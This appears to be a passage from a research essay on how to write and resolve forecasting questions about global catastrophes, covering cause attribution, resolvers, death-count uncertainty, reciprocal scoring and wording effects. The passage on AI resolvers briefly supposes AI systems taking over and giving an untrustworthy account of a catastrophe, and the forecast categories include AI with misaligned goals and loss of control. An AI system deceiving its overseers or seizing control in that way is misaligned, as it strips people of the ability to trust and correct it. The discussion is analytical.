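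In the invented disaster, doctors would record influenza for people who died of influenza, and war injuries or starvation for most of the others. Death certificates probably wouldn't mention the misdirected grain shipments, so AI would be assigned almost no deaths, although 350 million people would have lived without its failure. A question that relies on recorded causes of death will systematically undercount deaths from any danger that works by making other dangers worse.

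### Influenza and the First World War

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 is the nearest historical match. It began in the last year of the First World War and killed far more people than the fighting. Most histories count deaths from the two separately, as death certificates would. But troop trains, troopships and crowded camps helped spread the virus, and influenza and pneumonia killed about as many American servicemen as combat did. If a soldier died of influenza in a training camp, the underlying cause of death is disease, even if he would have survived had there been no war.

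The world had about 1.8 billion people, so a threshold of 2% would have required 36 million deaths. The war itself killed roughly 17 million, which falls short. Influenza killed about 54 million, or 3% of humanity, at the low end of the usual range. The war would pass the threshold if at least 19 million of those influenza deaths, or about 35%, would not have happened in peacetime.

The evidence on that share is mixed. Wartime censorship hid early outbreaks, and hunger had weakened many people in Europe. One hypothesis is that the war also made the virus more lethal, because armies moved the sickest soldiers through crowded trains and hospitals while those with mild cases stayed where they were. But India, thousands of kilometers from the Western Front, lost more people than any other country. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population after a civilian ship arrived from New Zealand,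 while American Samoa kept the disease out with a quarantine. Steamships and railways would have carried the virus around the world in peacetime too, as they did in the pandemic of 1889–90.

A resolver could reasonably attribute 10% of the influenza deaths to the war and answer NO, or attribute 50% and answer YES. More than a century of research has not settled which share is right. Whoever resolves a question about 2100 will probably have less time and worse records.

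The question about influenza is much easier. The disease alone killed 54 million people, which passes the threshold, so a resolver judging only whether a pandemic killed 2% of humanity doesn't have to decide what the war contributed. Resolution is harder when the question is about the factor that made the killing worse, as AI does in the invented disaster.

### Five ways to write the question

A question writer who expects several causes has five main options. The table applies each to the invented disaster.

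| Design | Result | What the forecast measures |
|---|---|---|
| One exclusive label | War, or void if "principal" means a majority | The chance that a cause is the main one |
| Several YES answers | YES for war, disease and AI | The chance that the catastrophe needed a cause |
| Fractional resolution | War 50%, disease 35%, AI 15%; or a third each | A cause's expected share |
| A "mixed" category | Mixed, if a single cause needs a majority | The chance that one cause dominates |
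| No cause clause | YES | The total risk |

An exclusive label produces forecasts that add up to 100%, but it needs categories that don't overlap. In Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, traders forecast the main cause of a disaster involving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The leading answers are misaligned goals at 21%, use by bad actors at 18% and loss of control at 14%. Other answers include weak safety protocols and a lack of global coordination. A single disaster could easily involve all five, since people would be likely to lose control of a badly tested system with the wrong goals. The market resolves N/A if authoritative sources reach no clear consensus, which seems the most likely outcome. Someone resolved it early, and the platform reopened it because no disaster had happened.

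Rosenberg and colleagues had more success with exclusive labels by making them narrower. Their survey on long-term outcomes separated extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction caused intentionally by AI, and extinction caused unintentionally by AI. The concerned group's medians for 2100 were 0.5%, 12% and 3%, so its members were mainly worried about AI that kills people on purpose, which a single question about AI extinction could not have shown. The labels work partly because humanity can go extinct only once, whereas a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity can be followed by another.

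If more than one cause can resolve YES, each gets its own but-for question. This design is the most useful for someone deciding what to prevent, because the answer for AI is an estimate of how often removing AI would have kept the toll below the threshold. It also lets a writer set a standard of proof for each cause. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, for example, the resolver looks for reputable sources that consider it highly likely that bioengineering caused the event. The disadvantage is that readers will be tempted to add the answers together.

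Fractional resolution divides the payout among the causes. If AI were assigned 15% of the responsibility for a collapse, a question about AI would resolve at 15% instead of YES or NO. If s is AI's share and q is the forecast, the logarithmic score becomes s ln q + (1 − s) ln(1 − q). This has the same form as the expected score for an event with probability s, so a forecaster maximizes their expected score by setting q to their expected value of s.

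The Manifold market *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* uses a simple version, with nuclear, AI, pandemic and climate disasters as the possible answers. If an AI disaster sets off another kind, the market resolves equally to AI and to the main source of human harm, if that source is on the list. If the AI failure starts the hypothetical war, nuclear weapons and AI would each get half, and the influenza would get nothing despite its Shapley share of 350 million deaths. If the armies had used only conventional weapons, AI would apparently get everything, because conventional war is not on the list.

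More generally, an expected share does not distinguish between two quite different beliefs. One forecaster may think that every catastrophe will resemble the invented example, with AI adding 15% of the deaths. Another may think that AI will cause 15% of catastrophes by itself and play no part in the rest. Both should answer 15%. But if the first forecaster is right, making AI safe would keep every disaster below the threshold, while if the second is right, it would prevent only about one catastrophe in seven.

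A "mixed" category accurately describes disasters with no dominant cause, but the question writer must define "dominant". If a dominant cause is one with more than half the deaths by Shapley share, the invented disaster is mixed, but one more death attributed to war would classify it as a war. The category could also become so broad that readers learn very little from it. Almost any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would disrupt food, medicine and government at once, so forecasters who think this through might put most of their probability on "mixed".

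Dropping the cause clause gives the most reliable estimate of total risk, since nobody has to decide who or what was responsible. Writers can then study causes through conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if some other event happened. The nuclear study included such forecasts alongside its main question. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. A resolver can check whether such an invasion has happened without deciding what caused a later war.

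Conditional forecasts overlap in the same way as attributable fractions. Williams and colleagues asked experts how much six policies would reduce the risk. The median expert expected a 25% reduction from a crisis communications network and 20% from failsafe reviews, in which nuclear-armed states look for ways that weapons might be used by accident. Those two add up to 45%, but the median for all six policies together was only 50%, presumably because experts expected several of the policies to prevent some of the same wars.

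For most purposes, the best choice is a question that doesn't mention cause, plus separate but-for questions that each state whether the test applies to the whole catastrophe or to the deaths. Fractional shares are worth adding when somebody needs to divide a total, such as a budget. An exclusive label is the weakest of the five options for large disasters, because it requires naming a single cause, which is least accurate for disasters of that size.

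### Cause forecasts that add up to more than 100%

Metaculus's Ragnarök series has seven questions about what would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Forecasters give 25% to AI, 23% to bioengineered organisms, 22% to nuclear war, 20.6% to "other risks", 10% to climate change or geoengineering, 9% to natural pandemics and 2.5% to nanotechnology. These add up to about 112%, although the figures come from slightly different dates. An earlier set of forecasts on the same questions added up to 132%.

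If "principally" allows only one cause per catastrophe, and there is only one catastrophe, the probabilities should add up to at most 100%. They could add up to less, since a disaster like the invented one might have no principal cause. But the titles use only the phrase "due to" for each danger, which sounds more like a but-for test. On that reading, the sum is the average number of YES answers forecasters expect per catastrophe. A total of 112%, or 1.12 YES answers per catastrophe, would then be coherent, and even low, because the invented disaster alone would produce three.

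The series also runs until 2100, long enough for a nuclear catastrophe in 2035 and a biological one in 2070. If each question resolves YES when any catastrophe has the cause named in that question, both could resolve YES even under the strictest exclusive wording. A question writer can prevent this by asking only about the first catastrophe.

Apart from wording, some of the excess may arise because different people answer each question and because medians need not add up to 100%, even when the same people answer every question consistently. For example, three forecasters might each split their probability evenly between two causes, with one choosing AI and war, another AI and disease, and the third war and disease. Each forecaster's answers add up to 100%, but the median for each cause is 50%, so the medians add up to 150%.

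This happened on a smaller scale in the adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would bring about one of several bad outcomes, such as extinction or a halving of the population. The skeptics' medians were 7.6% for before 2100, 12% for the following century, 20% for the period from 2200 to 3023, and 70% for never. The answers were meant to be mutually exclusive, but the medians add up to 109.6%. The concerned group's medians add up to 99%. The 12-point excess in the Ragnarök series is therefore weak evidence that forecasters misread "principally".

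A question's format can force the probabilities of its answers to add up to 100%. The four prices in Manifold's market on the next disaster do so because the answers share one payout. Manifold's market on AI developers lets several answers resolve YES, and its prices add up to 370%. Taken literally, this means traders expect between three and four organizations to be responsible for human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with a main rule that names the developer of the "most causally responsible" system. But the market has only eight traders, and seven of its thirteen answers are priced at exactly 28%, so most of the prices probably don't reflect anyone's considered opinion.

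Readers who use the Ragnarök figures have to decide whether to scale them down. Dividing by 1.12 turns AI's 25% into about 22%, which is right only if the causes are exclusive. The choice matters more for people who multiply the forecasts. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) used the series to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe when the forecasts were 38% for a catastrophe and 46% for AI as its cause, which multiply to about 17%. If forecasters took "principally" seriously, that figure leaves out every collapse in which AI was necessary but not the main cause, so it understates how much of the risk would disappear if AI were safe.

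Forecasts for individual causes can also add up to less than the forecast for total risk. In the XPT, superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for natural and engineered pathogens combined, and 0.05% for dangers that humans do not create, such as asteroids. Hadshar reports that the organizers asked about total risk separately and that the median was 9.05%, about one percentage point above the sum. The gap could arise because medians need not add up and because the surveys differed. But some of it may come from disasters like the invented one, in which a billion people die and no single cause accounts for 800 million of the deaths. Such a disaster would resolve the question about total risk YES and, if the resolver counted deaths cause by cause, every question about a single cause NO.

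## Deciding who resolves the question, and on what data

The resolver has to apply the threshold, the time window and the cause clause to a disaster, using whatever figures exist afterward. They might have to choose between death tolls that differ by hundreds of millions, with most of the usual sources gone.

### Staff, creators and token holders

Metaculus lets only administrators resolve questions, not question writers or other community members. This keeps the decision away from people who care how their own question turns out. But Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones. An administrator can look up a population figure in that time but can't determine whether AI caused a famine.

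Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the platform. A council is a person or group, named in the criteria, whose decision settles the question. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement. A question about 2100 needs that provision because few people senior enough to be named today will be alive then.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on events with real money, also decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, Kalshi applies the contract's rules to information from a source the contract names, usually within hours. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a review committee that handles ambiguous cases.

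Anyone can create a market on Manifold, as its *FAQ* explains, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. Creators know what they meant, and they can ask about things that strict criteria would miss, such as whether a country has really recovered from a war. But a creator may have bet on the outcome, and traders have to guess how one particular person will judge it. Few creators will still be using the site to resolve a question that closes in 2100.

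Polymarket, a real-money platform built on a blockchain, leaves most resolutions to its users. Under Polymarket's current rules, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. After a dispute, somebody proposes an answer again. A second dispute sends the question to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and the whole process takes four to six days. Voters can choose yes, no, unknown or too early, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*

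The vote needs no central authority, but voters have an incentive to side with the majority, so it finds the truth only if they expect one another to vote truthfully. Voting power is also concentrated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, reports that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes, and that the largest thirteen had enough to pass any answer. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no independent check on the result if voters manipulate it. They propose a second stage in which a trusted reviewer can identify a wrong vote and take money from those who cast it.

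More than half of the disputes that Liu and colleagues examined arose because someone proposed an answer too early. A token vote is a reasonable way to correct such mistakes, but token holders have no particular skill at estimating famine deaths. The trusted reviewer would face the same difficulties as any other expert.

### Statistical bodies and expert panels

The question writer can instead name a statistical body, such as the UN Population Division, whose staff compile figures for other purposes and have no stake in the forecast. The writer still has to say whether the question is about the published figure or about the truth, with the figure as evidence. Metaculus hosts both kinds and acknowledges that which is intended is often unclear. If the threshold were a 10% fall in population, and the UN reported 10.1% but later corrected it to 9.8%, a question about the first published figure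 would stay YES, while a question about the truth would change to NO.

A statistical body counts people and deaths but doesn't judge whether AI was to blame, so applying most cause clauses takes a panel. The XPT's nuclear question goes to "a panel of experts" if reasonable people disagree about whether the event has occurred, which avoids convening a panel after a century without a catastrophe. But the criteria don't specify the panel's size, its members' fields, the majority it needs, who appoints it, or who decides whether a disagreement is reasonable. Forecasters therefore have to guess what sort of panel they will get, and nuclear strategists might treat famine deaths quite differently than epidemiologists would.

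Rosenberg and colleagues specified a panel made up half of global-health researchers and half of longtermists, who give special weight to effects on the distant future. All would come from Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The mix makes it harder for one outlook to decide the answer, especially since more than 80% of the panel must agree before AI can count as the cause. On a panel of ten, that means at least nine votes, including at least four of the five from each half.

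The weakness of this panel is that everyone on it works for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff had also referred some of the concerned participants to the study, so panelists might be judging a dispute in which their colleagues had chosen some of the people on one side. There is no evidence that this would bias them, but a skeptic could reasonably object. The organization could also change before the question closes in 2100. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, less than three years into the question. The new name does no harm, but a merger or closure would leave no one to appoint the panel.

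### AI systems as resolvers

AI systems can resolve many ordinary questions accurately. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a Chainlink Labs study in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly resolved 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions. Answers people submitted to UMA's system were right 98.2% of the time. The model almost never failed on sports results but had trouble when an answer depended on the order of events.

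More recent models do better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved 1,499 questions, and another model, Opus 4.5, voted when they disagreed. An expert who checked 100 of the answers found four errors.

Two of those four are worrying for catastrophe questions. Three of the 100 questions should have been voided because their data sources were unavailable, and the system caught only one. The Gemini copies on their own would not have voided any of the 1,499, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Data would normally be missing after a catastrophe, so a resolver that skips this check could give a confident answer with no basis.

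Disagreement between models is a useful sign that their answer may be wrong. Kota had three inexpensive models answer 1,189 Kalshi questions, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83% of the time. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 98% of those. Letting them debate lowered overall accuracy to about 76%, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded the others to abandon correct answers. Kota suggests having AI systems settle the clear cases and leaving the rest to people.

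Language models may be able to help with the rest too. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best model's answers matched the final resolution 90% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the token-holder system, which may itself have been wrong.

An AI resolver has a conflict of interest in judging whether AI caused a catastrophe. If AI systems had taken over, nobody could rely on their account of what happened.

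### Which resolvers would survive

A question can resolve YES only if someone is left to resolve it. The table gives rough judgments for a near-future disaster that strikes most regions about equally. The figures for individuals assume that each person's survival is independent of everyone else's.

| Resolver | 10% of humanity dies | 50% dies | 95% dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Probably still working | Probably not | No |
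| The question's creator | 90% chance of being alive | 50% | 5% |
| Token vote | Works if power and internet do | Probably not | No |
| UN Population Division | Working, with long delays | Perhaps some national offices | No |
| Three of five named panelists | 99% chance of being alive | 50% | 0.1% |
| Panel that survivors may appoint | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| AI system | Works if data centers do | Doubtful | Very unlikely |

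It is optimistic to assume that resolvers' chances of survival are independent, because five colleagues in one city are likely to live or die together. The UN Population Division would probably keep working through an epidemic that killed 10% of humanity, but because it is in New York, it might not survive a nuclear war that killed as many.

Record-keeping can continue even when half the population dies. The Black Death killed perhaps half of the people in England, yet bishops' clerks kept registering the priests who replaced those who had died, and manorial courts kept recording tenants' deaths. Historians use these records to estimate the death toll, although their estimates still range from about a third of the population to 60%.

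That range would be precise enough to resolve a question with a 10% threshold, since every figure in it is far above 10%. Precision matters only when the loss is close to the threshold. A 10% question therefore needs a resolver that can count accurately after about a tenth of humanity has died, which is realistic. The Ragnarök near-extinction questions are much harder to resolve, because the resolver would have to distinguish a loss of 94% from one of 96% when no institution could run a worldwide census.

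Question writers can make it more likely that someone will be available to resolve the question by naming offices instead of people, listing successors on several continents, and letting surviving panel members choose new ones. These measures have no downside if the catastrophe never happens.

### Counting deaths when registration fails

Rich countries register almost every death, but many poor countries register fewer than half even in peacetime. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would overwhelm registration almost everywhere, so researchers would have to estimate the toll in other ways.

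Subtracting a census taken after a disaster from an earlier one gives the net decline in population, and adding the births between the two gives total deaths. (Migration affects this calculation only when it covers less than the whole world.) But small percentage errors in the two totals become a large percentage error in the difference. Suppose the best estimates are 8.30 billion people before a disaster and 7.40 billion after it, with standard errors of 1.5% and 3%. The estimated loss is 900 million, or 10.8%, but its standard error is about 250 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that the population fell by at least 10% is only about 61%.

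Surveys are quicker. Researchers visit a sample of households, ask who has died since some memorable date, and apply the death rate to the whole population. But a household in which everyone died has nobody left to answer. If a disaster wipes out 10% of households (of average size) and kills 3% of the people in the others, the true death rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 = 12.7%, but researchers who survey the survivors will find 3%. They can ask about neighbors and dead relatives to correct for this, but then several people may report the same death.

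Excess-death models compare the deaths in a period with the number expected from earlier years. They include deaths that a doctor attributed to something else, or that happened because hospitals were full. For countries without death data, the models estimate deaths from information such as income, infection rates and the experience of similar countries.

### COVID-19 and the Congo wars

Estimates of the COVID-19 pandemic's death toll differed by millions, even though it killed far less than 1% of humanity and left the world's statistical offices intact. Countries reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. In May 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for those two years, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Two months earlier, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center in Seattle, had estimated 18.2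 million, with a 95% range of 17.1 to 19.6 million.

The two ranges don't overlap. If a question asked whether the pandemic caused at least 17 million excess deaths in those years, a resolver relying on the WHO would confidently answer NO, and one relying on IHME would confidently answer YES. Each range covered the uncertainty within one team's model but not the possibility that the model was wrong. In 2024 IHME published a new estimate of 15.9 million, below its earlier range.

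Some of the disagreement came from missing data. Dozens of countries had no usable death figures for 2020 and 2021. India's government reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths, while the WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths there, using a method India rejected. Even with good data, estimates depended on the method. Germany registers practically every death, but the WHO still reduced its estimate for Germany from about 195,000 to 122,000 after changing how it calculated the expected number of deaths.

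That expected number was also at the center of the dispute over the Congo wars. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, ran a series of household surveys and estimated that 5.4 million more people than expected had died between August 1998 and April 2007, mostly from disease and malnutrition. An estimate of this kind is

excess deaths = (m − m₀) × N × t,

where m is the monthly death rate found in the survey, m₀ is the rate expected without the war, N is the population and t is the number of months. The committee set m₀ at 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month, an average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, argued that Congo had been much poorer than average before the war and that 2.0 was more plausible. With about 55 million people and 72 months, that change removes 0.0005 × 55 million × 72 ≈ 2 million deaths. The estimate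 for May 2001 to April 2007 falls from about 2.8 million to under 0.9 million, although the survey answers are the same.

The group also objected that the earliest surveys had covered unrepresentative areas. Two Belgian demographers, André Lambert and Louis Lohlé-Tart, worked from voter registration and older population data instead, because Congo had not held a census since 1984. They estimated about 200,000 excess deaths between 1998 and 2004. The difference in periods explains little of the gap between this estimate and 5.4 million. The answer to a question about whether the wars caused a million excess deaths would still depend on which researchers the resolver believed.

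The expected death rate matters less for the largest disasters. It mattered so much in Congo because the excess death rate was smaller than the ordinary one. Worldwide, about 315 million people die in an ordinary five years, so a 10% error in that figure changes the estimated toll by about 32 million, or 0.4% of humanity. When a tenth of humanity has died, counting the survivors is likely to be the larger problem.

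### When the error range crosses the threshold

IHME's first estimate of COVID-19 deaths was 22% higher than the WHO's. If two teams disagreed by the same proportion after a much larger disaster, their estimates would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 830 million deaths whenever the lower estimate was between 680 and 830 million, or 8.2–10% of humanity.

If the frequency of disasters is inversely proportional to their size, as Steinhardt's historical lists suggest, about 18% of the disasters that pass the threshold on the higher team's count would fail it on the lower team's. A forecaster who gives 10% when the higher team is the source should give about 8.2% when the lower team is. That difference is modest compared with the disagreements between forecasters, but the choice of team would decide the resolution if the question depended on one of those disasters.

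Suppose the threshold is 830 million deaths. Two years after such a disaster, agency A estimates 850 million deaths, with a 95% range of 700 million to 1 billion, and agency B estimates 800 million, with a range of 710 to 890 million. Three years later, A lowers its estimate to 815 million.

| Rule in the criteria | Answer |
|---|---|
| A's first central estimate | YES |
| A's central estimate after five years | NO |
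| B's central estimate | NO |
| Average of the first two central estimates | NO; 825 million |
| YES only if A's whole first range is above the threshold | NO |
| Void if A's first range includes the threshold | Void |

Under A's first estimate, there is about a 60% chance that the true toll reached 830 million, so neither YES nor NO is clearly right. But any rule in the table would let forecasters know in advance what they are forecasting. Without a rule, the resolver could choose the answer after seeing the estimates.

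A good rule specifies the source, which of its figures to use, and when to check it. *TEAMOUTCOME*, which Kalshi uses for sports contracts, is a useful model for choosing the source and the timing. It ranks sources from the official league down to broadcasters and ignores revisions made after the contract expires. A catastrophe question could use similar wording: "This question resolves by the central estimate in the latest edition of source A available five years after the deaths occurred. If A has published no estimate, use B, then C. If none of them has published one, a panel decides which answer is more likely."

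The central estimate is usually the best figure to name. Requiring the whole range to be above the threshold makes YES harder to reach when the data are poor, and the worst disasters will probably have the poorest data. Voiding every uncertain case leaves forecasters unscored on many of the close ones. A five-year wait allows time for a census and for researchers to find one another's mistakes. A much longer wait adds little and increases the risk that the source will disappear.

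These rules make the resolution predictable, but the estimate it relies on may still be wrong. If the source is biased, a good forecast of the resolution has to account for the bias. For example, a forecaster who expects governments to hide deaths should give a lower probability to a question that resolves on official counts than to the catastrophe itself.

### Treating the population as observable

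Some forecasters assume that a question's answer will be known without measurement. In *STAT 165 Final Project*, a student forecasting project, Bobick and Mackin (2024) estimated when the world population will fall to 400 million. They expected most sources to be out of date after a mass extinction, so they treated the population as "directly observable" and cited the Ragnarök series as a precedent.

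The convention has the advantage of separating the probability of the disaster from the probability that a statistical office will survive to report it. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of losing 95% of humanity, and that no one would be able to confirm it, can still answer 3%. If the criteria required a published UN figure, the same person should answer close to zero, and readers would learn almost nothing about the danger from that forecast.

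But the convention does not guarantee that forecasters will be scored, so it loses the usual incentive to report honestly. Even a perfect head count would not answer Bobick and Mackin's question, because they exclude people with a brain implant they cannot live without. A clause about cause is harder still to resolve, because nobody could observe how many people would have died if AI had not existed. The writer would have to assume an all-knowing resolver, who could also answer "Did civilization collapse?", provided the question defined collapse.

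The assumption therefore works best for a plain population threshold and an extreme loss. At a 10% threshold, a named source is better because institutions would probably survive. A question can combine the two by using published figures if they exist and asking forecasters to assume an accurate count if they don't.

### Reciprocal scoring

If no outcome will be available, organizers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting another group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict them is to look for it too. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the Schelling point, the answer people choose when they have to coordinate without communicating.

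Rewarding forecasters for matching one another's answers can have more than one stable outcome. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, all repeat 100 million from a quick search, or all do careful research and arrive at 500 million. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if the others know that one of them will always do the careful research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, only the third outcome is stable.

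Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that could be resolved. In June 2021, 1,284 online recruits forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for accuracy under a Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Those in the second could win $100 for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, received prizes by lottery.

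On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. The Brier and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

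This is good evidence that people work as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself, because the superforecasters had a prize for predicting the real outcomes and were not trying to predict the other participants' forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, notes that the design was closer to proxy scoring, in which an independent estimate stands in for the outcome. The evidence also comes only from questions that resolved within a month, on subjects where anyone could look up recent figures.

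The second study used the full method. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or school closures. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, including the low rank of contact tracing. The evidence was weaker for the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

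They were much less successful at predicting the total. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but there were 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams drawn from the same kind of people can make the same mistake independently, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. Ordinary scoring might not have produced better forecasts in August 2020, but it would have exposed the error afterward.

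### Does it reward truth or agreement?

The review describes reciprocal scoring as "Output Agreement in groups", after an older method that pays two people for giving the same answer. Karger and colleagues use a simple model to argue that agreement and truth coincide. A forecaster reports f, the truth is θ, and the average of the other forecasts is f̄. If α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right and π is the prize for matching the others, the best report is

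f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π).

In the model, each forecaster has only their own unbiased evidence. That evidence gives them the same best guess for the truth and for the others' average, so they report it honestly.

The argument weakens when everyone has seen the same published estimate, as they usually have on catastrophe questions. Suppose the published figure is 2% and a forecaster's own, equally reliable research suggests 20%. An honest forecast is 11%. But the forecaster knows that the others have seen the 2% and have not seen this research. If everyone cares equally about truth and the prize, and reasons this way, each gives their own evidence only a third of the weight, and this forecaster reports 8%. If they care only about the prize, everyone ignores their own research and reports 2%.

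Large teams that share what they find can reduce this problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of discovering a piece of evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster then has little reason to leave that evidence out. Karger and colleagues also asked participants in the COVID-19 study whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had, and 7 said their reports sometimes differed from their beliefs, with an average difference of about 15%.

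Shared evidence helps less when people disagree about how to interpret it. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups read the same material and discussed it for weeks, but the skeptics' median for AI catastrophe still ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. An organizer who scored everyone against one group's answers would reward forecasters for agreeing with that group. Randomly assigning people to mixed teams avoids openly favoring either side, but the median then depends on how many people the organizer recruited from each. For a dispute like this, asking participants to predict each group's median separately is more informative, because it tests whether each side understands the other without treating either side's answer as the outcome.

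## How much the wording changes the forecast

The largest known effect of wording on a catastrophe forecast comes from a public survey that FRI ran alongside the XPT. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. The median was 6% among the XPT's experts and 1% among its superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%.

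In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI asked for odds instead. Respondents completed the phrase "1-in-X" after reading ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

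### Odds or examples?

FRI changed both the format of the answer and the examples at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Separating the two effects would take four groups, but the survey had only two.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| Answer as odds | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The format could matter because most everyday percentages lie between 1% and 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because 0.0001% looks strange. People usually see odds for lotteries and freak accidents, where a million to one is ordinary. But the examples could matter just as much, and the median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president. A reader of the results suggested testing the missing combinations by giving some people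 the lightning example as a percentage and others the odds of common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

The odds answer is not a reliable measure of what the public believes. According to Hadshar, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's odds for extinction from all causes were about 650 times lower than that. Most respondents probably had no settled number in mind and relied on the scale the survey gave them.

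An FRI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament itself. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. This is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be very large. If the effect on superforecasters were a thousand times smaller, asking them for odds would turn their 1% into about 1 in 75,000.

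Experienced forecasters seem to have trouble with very small numbers. In the adversarial collaboration, one skeptic's forecast of AI catastrophe rose a hundredfold, from 0.000001% to 0.0001%. This participant, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, was still arguing over how many zeros to use and made the last change with "very little in the way of logic". Another skeptic mistyped a forecast by a factor of ten and noticed only later.

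### Three extinction questions for AI researchers

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts isolate the effect of wording better, because each researcher receives one version of a question at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey had three versions of a question about extinction.

| What researchers put a probability on | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
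|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second version is narrower than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. A consistent forecaster would not rate it as more likely, yet its median forecast is twice as high.

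The medians exaggerate this difference. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose 10%. The share of researchers giving at least 10% was only 4 percentage points higher when the question mentioned control, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The 100-year limit left the median at 5% but lowered that share by 6 points, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger for the time limit than for the mention of control.

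AI Impacts considers the 5% figure robust because it holds across these versions (*FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, 2025). Researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But all of these people answered in percentages, so the problem that appeared in FRI's public survey could also be present here. They may have given the same figure because they share an opinion, or because they tend to write 5% when they mean "unlikely".

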